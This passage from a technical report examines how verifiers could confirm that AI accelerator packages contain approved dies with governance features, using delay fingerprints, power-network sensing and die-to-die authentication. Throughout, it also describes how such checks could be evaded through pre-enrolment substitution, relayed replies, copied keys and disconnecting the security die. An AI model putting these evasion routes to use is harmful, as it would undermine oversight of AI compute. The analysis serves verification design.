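where m is the average reading for a design, s its standard deviation and n the number of traces. They treated two designs as different if t was above 4.5 or below −4.5. They also used a second measure, the Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distribution of readings and doesn't assume a normal curve.

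The researchers tested an AMD VU37P, an FPGA with three logic dies and HBM in one package. They put the loads and sensors in the first logic die and varied the design in the other two. With 1,000 traces per set, they could distinguish two logically identical designs, one using 129 interposer links and the other 133. With 500 traces, they detected a change in the routing of a circuit on the third die, the one farthest from the sensors. They also detected a hardware Trojan (a small malicious circuit) that they had added to an encryption unit in the second die. When they measured the clean encryption unit twice, the two sets stayed within the 4.5 limit.

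Monfared and colleagues made all these changes by reprogramming the FPGA, without swapping any die or altering the memory. The reference and test readings therefore came from the same silicon, with the same random variation, in the same package. But a verifier looking for a substituted die would usually have to compare one package with another.

The t-test also makes the results look more decisive than they would be in that situation. With 500 traces in each set, t reaches 4.5 when the averages differ by only 0.28 standard deviations of the measurement noise, or by 0.2 with 1,000 traces. More traces reduce the noise but not the real differences between two genuine packages, which could easily push t past 4.5 too. A test for a substituted die should instead compare any difference with the spread among genuine units, which this experiment did not measure.

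### Tests on physically different chips

External instruments offer some evidence about that spread. In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) connected a network analyser to the power supply of 12 microcontrollers of one type and 10 of another. The analyser sends in a wave at each frequency and measures the fraction reflected, S₁₁, which gives the impedance Z = Z₀(1 + S₁₁)/(1 − S₁₁), where Z₀ is the impedance of the cable. Genuine chips of the same type gave similar but not identical curves. Safa and colleagues treated a chip as suspect if its curve went more than three standard deviations above or below the average.

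Safa and colleagues then ran one chip of each type for 216 hours at 5.5 volts instead of the usual 3.3, to imitate years of use. Both curves moved outside the band at some frequencies. They wanted to catch recycled chips sold as new, so this counted as a success, but a verifier checking accelerators in data centres would get a false alarm from a genuine chip that had aged. The verifier would also need to allow for chance readings outside the band. If readings follow a normal distribution, a new genuine chip would fall outside it at about 14 of the 5,000 measured frequencies, on average.

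Other instruments need no electrical contact. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) sent a radio signal at a chip and analysed the reflection, which changes as the circuits inside switch. They trained their detector on one physical chip and tested it on nine others. It found inactive Trojans in every affected measurement and raised no false alarms, so variation between units does not always hide a small change. *Near-Field Microwave Sensing for Chip-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) criticises this approach for requiring careful tuning to each chip and protection from radio noise and temperature changes. It instead describes a small resonator, held a few millimetres above the package, that detected changes in a 28-nanometre FPGA. This method requires the verifier to have a known-good sample and to stop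 the chip's clock.

The most relevant test used chips whose silicon physically differed. In *Rapid, Non-Destructive Detection of Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, Nechiyil, Lee and Chapman placed chips in a microwave cavity and measured how they changed the cavity's response. The US Air Force Research Laboratory supplied one normal group and five groups made from altered layout files. When the software was trained on both normal and altered chips, its average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was above 0.98 out of 1. It did less well when trained only on normal chips. Nechiyil and colleagues also warn that very small changes may not affect the response enough to be detected.

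If a company lawfully makes a die both with and without a governance feature, a verifier could obtain packages of both versions and train a classifier on them. The verifier would need several production batches of each version, or the classifier might learn to distinguish batches rather than versions. If a producer made the version without the feature in secret, the verifier could train the classifier only on approved units.

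Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, address this harder case for microcontrollers. They record the power a chip uses while it runs a standard program, and train a neural network only on normal recordings so that it can flag unusual ones. They propose the method as a middle tier between functional tests and laboratory analysis. They acknowledge that genuine but aged parts can resemble counterfeits and that representative reference data can be hard to get. Like CT, such a screen could help a verifier choose which accelerators to take apart.

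Testing an accelerator from outside would be harder than testing a microcontroller, because a metal lid blocks radio waves and a single reading mixes the effects of many dies. Moving a probe across the package might partly separate these effects. *Identification of Counterfeit Integrated Circuits using a Low-Cost Near-Field Microprobe Scanning Setup* (Koegel, Brand and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap scanner of this kind for ordinary chips.

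### From test chips to an AI accelerator

An accelerator that uses a kilowatt at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. If its designer allows the voltage to dip by 40 millivolts when the current jumps by 500 amperes, the impedance of the power delivery network has to stay below 80 micro-ohms. A test load of one ampere would then move the voltage by at most 80 microvolts, or 0.01% of the supply voltage. The compute dies could provide a much larger load by switching their arithmetic units on and off together, but the measurement would then rely on the dies it is supposed to check.

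The power network is also only partly shared between dies. The interposer in AMD's FPGAs has separate power planes for the core logic, the external connections and the memory interfaces, partly to keep noise from spreading. For the same reason, a sensor in an I/O die might respond only weakly to a change in an HBM base die. The signal also fades with distance, so a large package would probably need sensors in several dies.

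A governance feature may be too small for its absence to stand out from normal variation between units. Suppose that leaving out Petrie's security blocks, about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors, changed the impedance at some frequency by the same percentage, and that genuine units varied with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. Testing about 650 units of each version would be enough to detect a difference between the two groups (t = 4.5), but a reading from one unit would be almost useless for identifying its version. A full profile covers many frequencies, and some may separate the versions better. Nobody has published the variation between units of a current accelerator, so it is not yet known whether any would.

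Temperature is easier to manage. In Deric and Holcomb's FPGA, heating the die by about 25 degrees Celsius lengthened the delays by 3.7 per cent on average, but some wires were twice as sensitive as others. Without a correction, the change in the paired values was almost as large as the difference between two separate FPGAs. Each wire's delay changed almost linearly with temperature, so Deric and Holcomb could remove most of the error by correcting each wire using the average change across all the wires. An inspector could also require the accelerator to be idle and at a set temperature.

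Less is known about ageing. Deric and Holcomb held half of their wires at logic one and half at logic zero between measurements, first at 25 degrees and then at 50, and found no difference between the groups. But the test lasted only hours, whereas an accelerator may run hot for years. If one wire in a pair slowed by 1 per cent more than the other, the difference between their delays would shift by about 6.7 picoseconds, which is more than the average difference of 5.9 picoseconds per pair between two separate FPGAs.

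Repairs could cause false alarms in power-network sensing. *ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2022) found that sensors on a chip could detect a probe near its package or slight polishing of the package's surface. *BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik, 2024) used similar sensors on a 16-nanometre chip to detect the steps needed to expose the back of its silicon. This sensitivity helps detect tampering, but replacing a heat sink might change the sensor readings in a similar way.

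Using several memory suppliers adds to normal variation because their stacks can have different base dies and wiring. A verifier would need a separate reference for each approved combination of parts, based on enough units to establish the normal spread.

### Who records the reference measurement

A reference measurement can't reveal a substitution made before the reference was recorded. If the assembler bonds an I/O die without the governance feature into a package and the verifier enrols that package the next day, the wrong die becomes part of the reference, and every later reading will match it. MITRE's patent *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects*, granted in June 2026, describes the same arrangement, in which the first signature can serve as the baseline for all later ones.

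Delay fingerprints therefore protect best against replacement after sale, which is already the hardest way to cheat, and do nothing to prevent substitution on the assembly line. They would be most useful on the links to the memory stacks, which have solder joints instead of hybrid bonds.

A power-network profile may have an advantage here, because the verifier can compare it with profiles from other packages. The verifier could measure a random sample of accelerators, take them apart, and keep the recordings from those that contain the right dies as a reference. The laboratory would then have checked that reference independently of the assembler. This method does not work for a delay fingerprint, which is different for every unit.

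| What happened | Delay fingerprint, compared with the unit's own record | Power-network profile, compared with verified units |
|---|---|---|
| Die without the feature installed before enrolment | Matches | Differs only if the effect exceeds normal variation |
| Die without the feature installed after enrolment | Differs | Differs only if the effect exceeds normal variation |
| Approved die replaced with another approved die | Differs | Probably within normal variation |
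| Firmware disables the feature | Matches | Uncertain |

If independent observers watch the dies go into the bonding machine, the verifier should record the package's fingerprint as soon as the package can run, before it leaves their supervision. A later match would then link an accelerator in a data centre to an assembly they had watched. Fingerprints for a million accelerators would take only about 6 gigabytes of storage, assuming 20 links per accelerator, 144 values per link and two bytes per value.

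The verifier may have to update the records as the accelerators age, and each update is another chance to enrol a substitute. The verifier could limit this risk by measuring often and accepting only small changes. It would also have to keep the records secret from the producer, who could otherwise program a device to report the expected values. Monfared and colleagues propose choosing the loads, sensors and frequencies at random for each check, so that replaying an old recording would not work, but their experiments did not test this against an attacker.

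These methods all depend on the die that makes the measurement. The I/O dies of an MI300X are well placed to time neighbouring dies, but someone who cheats by replacing an I/O die also replaces the sensor. The verifier has to establish by some other means that the measuring die is genuine and reports its readings accurately.

### Secrets that leak between dies

The electrical effects that allow one die to check another also allow it to spy. A circuit's power use depends on the data it is processing, so a sensor on the shared network may pick up traces of a neighbour's secret key. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) cite earlier demonstrations of this between circuits on one FPGA and between separate chips on the same board. They also simulated a communication die using its antenna to pick up signals from a small encryption circuit beside it, and concluded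 that the signals can reveal information about the neighbour's activity. The circuit was very simple, with an eight-bit key and a 130-nanometre process, so the result is limited evidence of how easily an attacker could steal a key from a busy accelerator.

Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that their method might allow such attacks if the sensors ran while the neighbouring die was working. The risk to governance depends on which secrets the package holds. A sensor next to the circuit that holds the private key for ping-based location checks would be a serious weakness. Petrie's off-switch is less exposed because the chip contains only a public key. Accelerator owners would also worry about their models and customers' data, particularly if a rival state had designed the measuring die. One precaution would be to run the sensors only at start-up, before the accelerator loads any keys or data,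 and then lock them off in hardware.

Timing sensors are also a poor defence against someone spying from outside the package. Deric and Holcomb estimated that a physical probe touching an interposer wire would slow its signal by about 4 per cent, enough to notice. *Evaluation of Defense and Attack Strategies for Chiplet-Based Systems* (2025), a later dissertation on the same kind of sensor, describes using a laser instead to read data from the circuits that drive the wires between dies in a VU9P. This took much less effort than probing a die's internal circuits. The laser altered the delays, but too little to distinguish reliably from the effects of noise and local heating, so the dissertation recommends disguising the data on the wires.

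## Having the dies authenticate one another

Cryptographic authentication identifies a die by a secret key stored inside it, which the die uses to generate replies that nobody could generate without the key. The check takes a fraction of a second and works over the internet, so a verifier could check every accelerator in a data centre overnight. The weak point is the key, because a reply shows only that the responder holds it, so the verifier also has to know how the key got into the die.

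### Challenge and response

In the simplest version, one die sends another a random number n that it has never used before. The second die replies with r = HMAC(k, n), where k is the key they share and HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. The first die does the same calculation and compares the results. Replaying an old reply fails because the next number will be different, and nobody can feasibly work out k from the replies.

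Because both dies hold the same key, anyone who extracts it from one can impersonate the other. Public-key signatures avoid this problem. The second die signs n with a private key that never leaves it, and the first die checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate signed by the manufacturer links that public key to a model and serial number. This matters for a treaty because a rival state could hold every public key and still be unable to forge a reply. Shared keys need less circuitry and work faster, so they remain attractive for links inside a package.

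Dies need to authenticate one another even when the link between them is encrypted. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* warns that if the two ends set up the encrypted session insecurely, an attacker may substitute a malicious chiplet, and the link would then be encrypted but connected to the wrong die.

### What happens when the package starts

Suppose each of the 12 logic dies in a package like the MI300X has a private key, and one I/O die is the root of trust. No accelerator is publicly known to do everything described here, but existing standards cover most of the steps.

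At power-on, the root die runs a small program from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. The program checks the signature on the die's main firmware and computes its hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the firmware changes. Many designs then follow a scheme called DICE, which derives the signing key from a permanent secret and the hash:

K = f(secret, hash of the firmware)

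Altered firmware therefore receives a different key and cannot sign as the approved version.

The root die next finds its neighbours over a management link and requests their certificates. It checks the manufacturer's signature on each certificate, then sends each die a random number. Each die signs the number together with the hash of its firmware and settings such as whether its test port is open. If a reply is missing or wrong, the root die can keep that die from starting.

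Later, the verifier sends the accelerator a random number of its own. The root die combines the identities, hashes and settings of all 12 dies into one statement, adds the verifier's number and signs the result, which is the package's attestation. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the statement with a list of approved firmware and with the package's declared composition.

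The most useful comparison is with a register of die identities. If an inspector recorded the public key of every die on an approved wafer, a valid signature links the package to that wafer. The verifier should also confirm that no identity appears in two packages.

A dishonest root die could invent entries for dies that are missing. To prevent this, the root die could forward the verifier's number to every die and return all their signatures instead of a summary. Checking them would be little work for the verifier. A million accelerators would return 12 million signatures, which one processor core checking a thousand a second would finish in less than three and a half hours.

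### How far the industry's standards reach

The most widely used protocol for this kind of authentication is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), published by DMTF, an industry association that sets standards for managing computers. The two sides first agree on a version and a set of algorithms. The requester then reads the responder's certificates, sends a challenge and asks for signed measurements of firmware and hardware settings. The responder's signature on its reply to the challenge also covers the earlier messages, so an attacker between the two sides cannot make them use a weaker algorithm without being detected. A responder can hold up to eight certificate chains, so it could hold an inspectorate's certificate alongside the manufacturer's.

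SPDM works the same way whether the responder is a whole accelerator or a single die. Servers normally use it to query the accelerator as one device, and reaching the dies inside requires a way to carry SPDM messages between them. DMTF (2023) and the UCIe Consortium, which maintains the Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express standard for links between chiplets, jointly planned to provide one during 2024. They would send MCTP, a management protocol that can carry SPDM, over UCIe's low-speed side channel. UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) also listed firmware authentication and SPDM in its outline of software for chiplets. DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM over MCTP Binding Specification* (2025) covers encrypted messages sent this way.

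UCIe also has its own management layer. Das Sharma explains in *UCIe 2.0 Specification* that one element in the package, the "management director", discovers and configures the chiplets and serves as the root of trust for management. It can reach chiplets that have no direct connection to the package's pins, which an outside tester could not query. But the whole layer is optional, so chiplet makers may leave it out.

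According to Semiconductor Engineering's *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*, this management layer operates independently of the data paths, so monitoring continues whatever the traffic. That helps with maintenance but limits what a verifier can learn from a reply, because an I/O die could reply correctly over the management layer while data flowed past a disabled interlock.

A newer addition to the UCIe standard checks individual dies more directly. UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* describes a hardened block in each chiplet, the Chiplet Trust Agent, and a Security Director that derives keys with the agents. The director uses these keys to check, at start-up and during operation, that each chiplet is in the expected state. The standard also defines the stages of a chiplet's life as manufacturing, integration, field operation, failure analysis and end of life. A verifier would want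 every die to report that it is in field operation, since test access may be open at other stages. The reporting mechanism, TRoCS, is now part of UCIe 4.0, which TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration* dates to 12 November 2026.

TRoCS authenticates individual dies to the director, but not to an outside verifier. It uses shared keys, so an outside verifier could check a chiplet's reply only by holding the same key, which would also let it forge replies. In practice, the verifier would have to accept the director's signed account of its neighbours. Today's leading accelerators also mostly lack the links that TRoCS depends on. The dies of the MI300X use AMD's own connections, and the two compute dies of Nvidia's Blackwell use Nvidia's.

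Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began publishing in 2022. It is a small circuit block, with firmware, that a designer builds into a chip to check and measure the chip's start-up code. It uses DICE to derive its keys. A designer could put a copy in every logic die, giving each die its own identity. A single copy in one I/O die would identify only that die and pass on whatever information it received about the others. Auditors can read Caliptra's source code, but each company turns it into its own layout, so a laboratory would still need the company's design file to check the silicon.

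Since the H100, each of Nvidia's data-centre accelerators has had a private key with which it can sign reports on its firmware and settings. Customers compare these reports with reference values that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia built this mainly for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the owner of the data centre. Its public documentation treats the accelerator as one device with one identity. A Blackwell accelerator's report is not known to include a separately signed identity for each compute die and memory stack. A regulator that distrusted Nvidia would also need reference values from an independent audit.

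| Mechanism | Who replies | Does it reach individual dies? |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | Any device with a key and the protocol | Only if each die has its own key and responder |
| UCIe 2.0 management | Management elements in the chiplets | Yes, where designers include it |
| UCIe TRoCS | A trust agent in each chiplet | Yes, but only the director can check the replies |
| Caliptra | The die that contains it | Only dies with their own copy |
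| Nvidia's attestation | The accelerator as a whole | Apparently not |
| HBM identification register | The memory stack | Reaches the stack, without a signature |

### What a memory stack can report

JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, specifies a test port for HBM stacks through which the processor can read an identification register. The register contains the manufacturer, capacity, serial number, number of memory layers, and the year, week and place of manufacture. The processor can also read the stack's temperature.

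None of this involves a key, so a substitute base die can return the same values. The HBM standards define no command for signing a random number, and no memory manufacturer is publicly known to ship a stack that holds a secret key. A processor can include a stack's serial number in a signed attestation, but the signature proves only that the processor reported that number.

Researchers have identified ordinary memory chips by checking which cells lose their charge first, and a similar method might work for HBM. However, it would identify only the memory dies, not the base die.

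Adding a key to the base die should now be feasible, since memory companies have begun to make base dies with logic processes. UCIe 4.0 also standardises links between processors and memory logic dies, which could give a trust agent in the base die a path to the director. Organising this would be harder, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would each have to install and certify keys, and a verifier would have to oversee all three.

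### A single authority or several

Designers disagree about which part of the package should do the checking. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* argues for a single authority that makes consistent decisions across vendors and versions, with every chiplet able to prove its identity. It lists chiplet substitution among the threats. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman object that a central authority is a single point of failure, and have published three protocols that rely on one progressively less.

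All three draw on multi-party computation, a way for several parties to calculate a result from their secrets without revealing those secrets to one another. One such method, the garbled circuit, can for example let two dies check whether their secret codes match. The first die writes the comparison as a network of logic gates and replaces the zeros and ones on every wire with random labels. For each two-input gate, it encrypts the four possible output labels, each under a different pair of input labels. The second die receives only one label per input, so it can decrypt only one of the four output labels, which it carries to the next gate. A further step, called oblivious transfer, gives the second die the labels for its own secret without revealing that secret to the first. The final output reveals only whether the codes match.

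*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) applies this idea to packages whose chiplets come from different vendors. Each vendor builds a circuit into its chiplet that generates a signature, scrambles it with random labels and hashes the result. A trusted chiplet from the integrator, the company that designs the package, compares this hash with what the vendor supplied. The package stores the verified hashes permanently and repeats the comparison at every start, disabling any chiplet that fails.

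The account of replay protection is hard to follow. Tashdid and colleagues rely on fresh random labels to make old replies useless, but they also compare each new hash with a stored one. Fresh labels would change the hash, so it would not match the stored one. If the labels stay the same, a recorded reply could work again.

*AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) replaces the single trusted chiplet with a group. The integrator's chiplets first check one another, then jointly check those from other vendors. Each holds only part of the secret information, so an attacker has to compromise several. If a chiplet fails the test, a different group repeats it over different wires, which helps distinguish a wrong chiplet from a broken connection.

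InterPUF uses the reconfigurable interposer as the root of trust. During enrolment, the interposer turns its delay pattern into a 256-bit code, R. Each chiplet then hashes its identity, its vendor signature and R into a commitment, which the interposer stores. At start-up, the chiplet and interposer run a garbled circuit to check that the chiplet can still reproduce the commitment. A chiplet moved to another interposer would fail this check because R would be different.

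The interposer can also look for altered wiring without an outside reference. It races two nearly identical routes against each other and speeds up the slower one in steps until it wins. Most pairs should need about the same number of steps, so a pair that needs far more or fewer may have something added to its wires. Tashdid and colleagues store the results at enrolment and repeat the test later. This should expose a change to a few routes, but an interposer built without a governance monitor from the start might have no unusual routes.

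iTrustlet keeps a central authority. Ewert, Neskovic and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package*, combine a PUF with authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also reveals any change to it. A conventional root of trust uses these to confirm that nobody has altered or replaced the chiplets. They add a hardware firewall, and iTrustlet protects updates to its rules. Of the four, this is closest to a governance feature, because the firewall can block activity after start-up.

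| Protocol | What it relies on | Test platform | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-SiP | One chiplet from the integrator | Synthesis for a 14-nanometre process | About 0.1 square millimetres per chiplet; 2 to 34 per cent more power |
| AuthenTree | A group of the integrator's chiplets | Simulation, 14-nanometre synthesis and FPGA prototyping | About 0.007 square millimetres per chiplet; 0.1 to 1.8 per cent more power |
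| InterPUF | The interposer and a trusted enrolment | Simulation and 14-nanometre synthesis | 0.008 square millimetres for one chiplet, 0.25 for 32 |
| iTrustlet | A conventional root of trust | FPGA and custom-chip implementations | Custom chip: 0.49 per cent more area, 1.2 per cent more power |

Synthesis means that software converted the design into logic gates and estimated their size, speed and power, without anyone making a chip. Tashdid and colleagues state that InterPUF had not yet run even on an FPGA, and they tested its delay patterns on five simulated chips. A simple statistical model trained on 8,000 challenges and responses predicted new responses correctly 47 per cent of the time, no better than chance, though more powerful models might do better.

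The repeatability of InterPUF's delay pattern is a bigger concern. Simulated responses agreed across repeated readings 98.2 per cent of the time, but a single wrong bit changes the whole hash. If each of 256 bits independently had a 98.2 per cent chance of being right, all 256 would be right in less than 1 per cent of attempts. The design therefore depends on discarding unstable bits and taking majority votes, and both must keep working as the silicon ages.

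The reported speeds need similar care. SAFE-SiP's slowest path takes 8.5 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to about 118 megahertz, although the paper also mentions 1 gigahertz. At the 100 megahertz used for synthesis, its 192 cycles would take 1.9 microseconds. AuthenTree's figure of under a microsecond is largely the time for one hash. InterPUF's figure of 5 to 30 microseconds per chiplet includes the exchange of a garbled circuit of up to a megabyte. Any of these times would be negligible when an accelerator starts.

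The added silicon area would also be small. Even SAFE-SiP's 0.1 square millimetres is less than 0.1 per cent of an MI300X compute die. AuthenTree and InterPUF give the same size for the hashing core in all five test designs, so their area figures are not independent. InterPUF's total also appears to leave out the hardware that would process the garbled circuits.

For a verifier, the choice of protocol matters less than which parties the verifier has to trust. AMD designed every logic die in the MI300X, so spreading the decision among several of them would not protect a regulator against AMD, although it would protect AMD against a faulty die. InterPUF similarly requires trust in the assembly contractor, because enrolment takes place on the contractor's test equipment. Tashdid and colleagues add a security module that signs the records, but they still assume that enrolment can be trusted.

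A verifier also may not need multi-party computation, which prevents an integrator from copying a vendor's secret signature while checking it. Ordinary public-key signatures already prevent this, because the private key never leaves the die. SPDM with a key in each die would be simpler to audit, unless the dies are too small for signature circuits.

### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply to a fresh challenge proves only that something with access to the right key computed it. A verifier needs other evidence for each further conclusion it wants to draw.

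| What the verifier wants to know | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| The neighbouring die sent the reply | A physical link between the key and that die |
| The die is of the approved design | Proof that only approved dies received certified keys |
| The governance circuit matches its design | A layout comparison or a test of the circuit itself |
| The accelerator depends on the circuit | An audit of the dies that the circuit is supposed to control |

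The research papers acknowledge the third gap. Tashdid and colleagues write that SAFE-SiP's authentication cannot detect a malicious circuit that leaves the signature circuit alone. AuthenTree leaves such circuits to separate testing, and InterPUF treats the inside of each chiplet as unknown. Authentication also cannot detect a missing circuit elsewhere on the die. A designer could remove the licensing logic from an I/O die, keep the authentication block and give the new version a valid key, and every die in the package would still authenticate correctly.

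A firmware measurement, such as a signed hash, can show that the right code was loaded if the governance feature is mostly firmware on a general-purpose controller, but there may be no code to measure if the feature is fixed circuitry. A die could instead report the result of a self-test, but a second version of the die could contain a circuit that always reports success.

### Relayed replies and copied keys

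A die without a valid key could pass each challenge to a genuine die elsewhere and return that die's correctly signed reply. Timing the replies is a weak defence because signing is slow compared with relaying a signal. If the signing time normally varies by 10 microseconds, a reply relayed through optical fibre from a kilometre away could arrive within the usual range.

The register of identities limits what a cheat gains from this. If every package must present its own set of registered dies, the cheat needs a genuine die for each substitute, which would use up approved dies and might show in the production count. A faster exchange would also help. Signals in a package travel roughly 15 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if a reply must arrive within a nanosecond of the challenge, the die that sends it must be less than 8 centimetres away. A die cannot produce a full signature that quickly,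 but it could send single-bit replies prepared in advance.

Copied keys are a more serious threat because a die that holds one needs no connection to a genuine die. In the simplest factory process, a computer generates a private key and writes it into the die's fuses. Whoever runs that computer can keep a copy and later write it into a second version of the die. At 48 bytes each, the private keys for all 12 logic dies in a million accelerators would take up less than 600 megabytes, so someone could carry them out of the factory on a memory stick.

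The die can instead generate its own key. Designing Electronics' *Securing the new chiplet era of semiconductor design* describes rebuilding a root key from the random values that a die's memory cells take when the power comes on. The die doesn't have to store the key, so the key isn't there when the power is off. If only the public key leaves the die, the factory never has a list of private keys that someone could copy.

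This makes the system depend on the certificate, because a second version of the die can also generate a valid key, and a dishonest manufacturer can certify that key as belonging to the approved design. The certificate is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. An inspector could read the public keys while the dies were still on an approved wafer and sign the list then. For the keys to exist at that stage, the foundry's testers would have to power up the part of each die that generates the key before anyone cut the wafer.

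### Dividing control of the keys

If inspectors cannot watch every step, several parties can each contribute part of the secret. The die would derive its key from all the parts, for example as K = f(s₁, s₂, s₃), with s₁ from the foundry, s₂ from the assembler and s₃ from the verifier. Nobody could calculate K without all three. Each party would have to deliver its part without the others seeing it, and the die would already have to be genuine, since a compromised one could leak every part it received.

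Caliptra includes a version of this. The owner of a chip can add new random values after delivery, and the chip then derives a second identity from them. Someone who had copied the factory secret earlier could not calculate the second identity. For a governance feature, the verifier would have to supervise this step, because the owner may be the party under suspicion.

The verifier could also accept a die only if the foundry, the manufacturer and an international inspectorate had all signed its public key. A dishonest manufacturer could not then certify a second version of the die on its own. This would need little or no new hardware, but the inspectorate would need some basis for signing, such as having examined dies from the same wafer.

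Physical measurements can add a check that does not depend on who issued the keys. If a neighbouring die measures signal delays on the wires during each cryptographic exchange, a relayed reply or copied key would not reproduce the timing fingerprint recorded at enrolment. The key links the die to the foundry's records and the fingerprint links it to its place in the package, but neither check would detect a die that was already wrong at enrolment.

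### Making the compute dies refuse

Authentication constrains an accelerator only if a failed check has consequences. The root die can keep its neighbours from starting, but that offers little protection if someone replaces the root die with one that lets every die start.

Each compute die should send a challenge to the security die or I/O die that carries the governance feature. The compute die would keep its arithmetic units off until it received a valid signature, which it would check with a public key fixed in its wiring. Anyone trying to bypass the feature would then have to alter the compute dies too. Petrie's off-switch blocks already contain circuits that check signatures, so a designer could combine them with this scheme.

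If the compute die checks the security die only at start-up, someone could let a genuine security die reply once and then disconnect it. The compute die could instead require a new signature every few minutes, or after a set number of operations, and stop if none arrived. Frequent checks take little computing time, but a brief fault in the security die could then interrupt a training run across thousands of accelerators. Designers could allow a grace period, but a cheat could then run without the security die for up to that long before having to reconnect it.

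The signature should also depend on the governance circuit having run. If the security die signs whenever its key block has power, the signature proves nothing about the meter or licence check beside it. A better design would let the signing key work only when the licence circuit supplies a current permit, or would include the meter's latest count in each signed message. Auditors would have to trace that connection in the security die, then confirm that no route through the compute die reaches the arithmetic units without passing the check.
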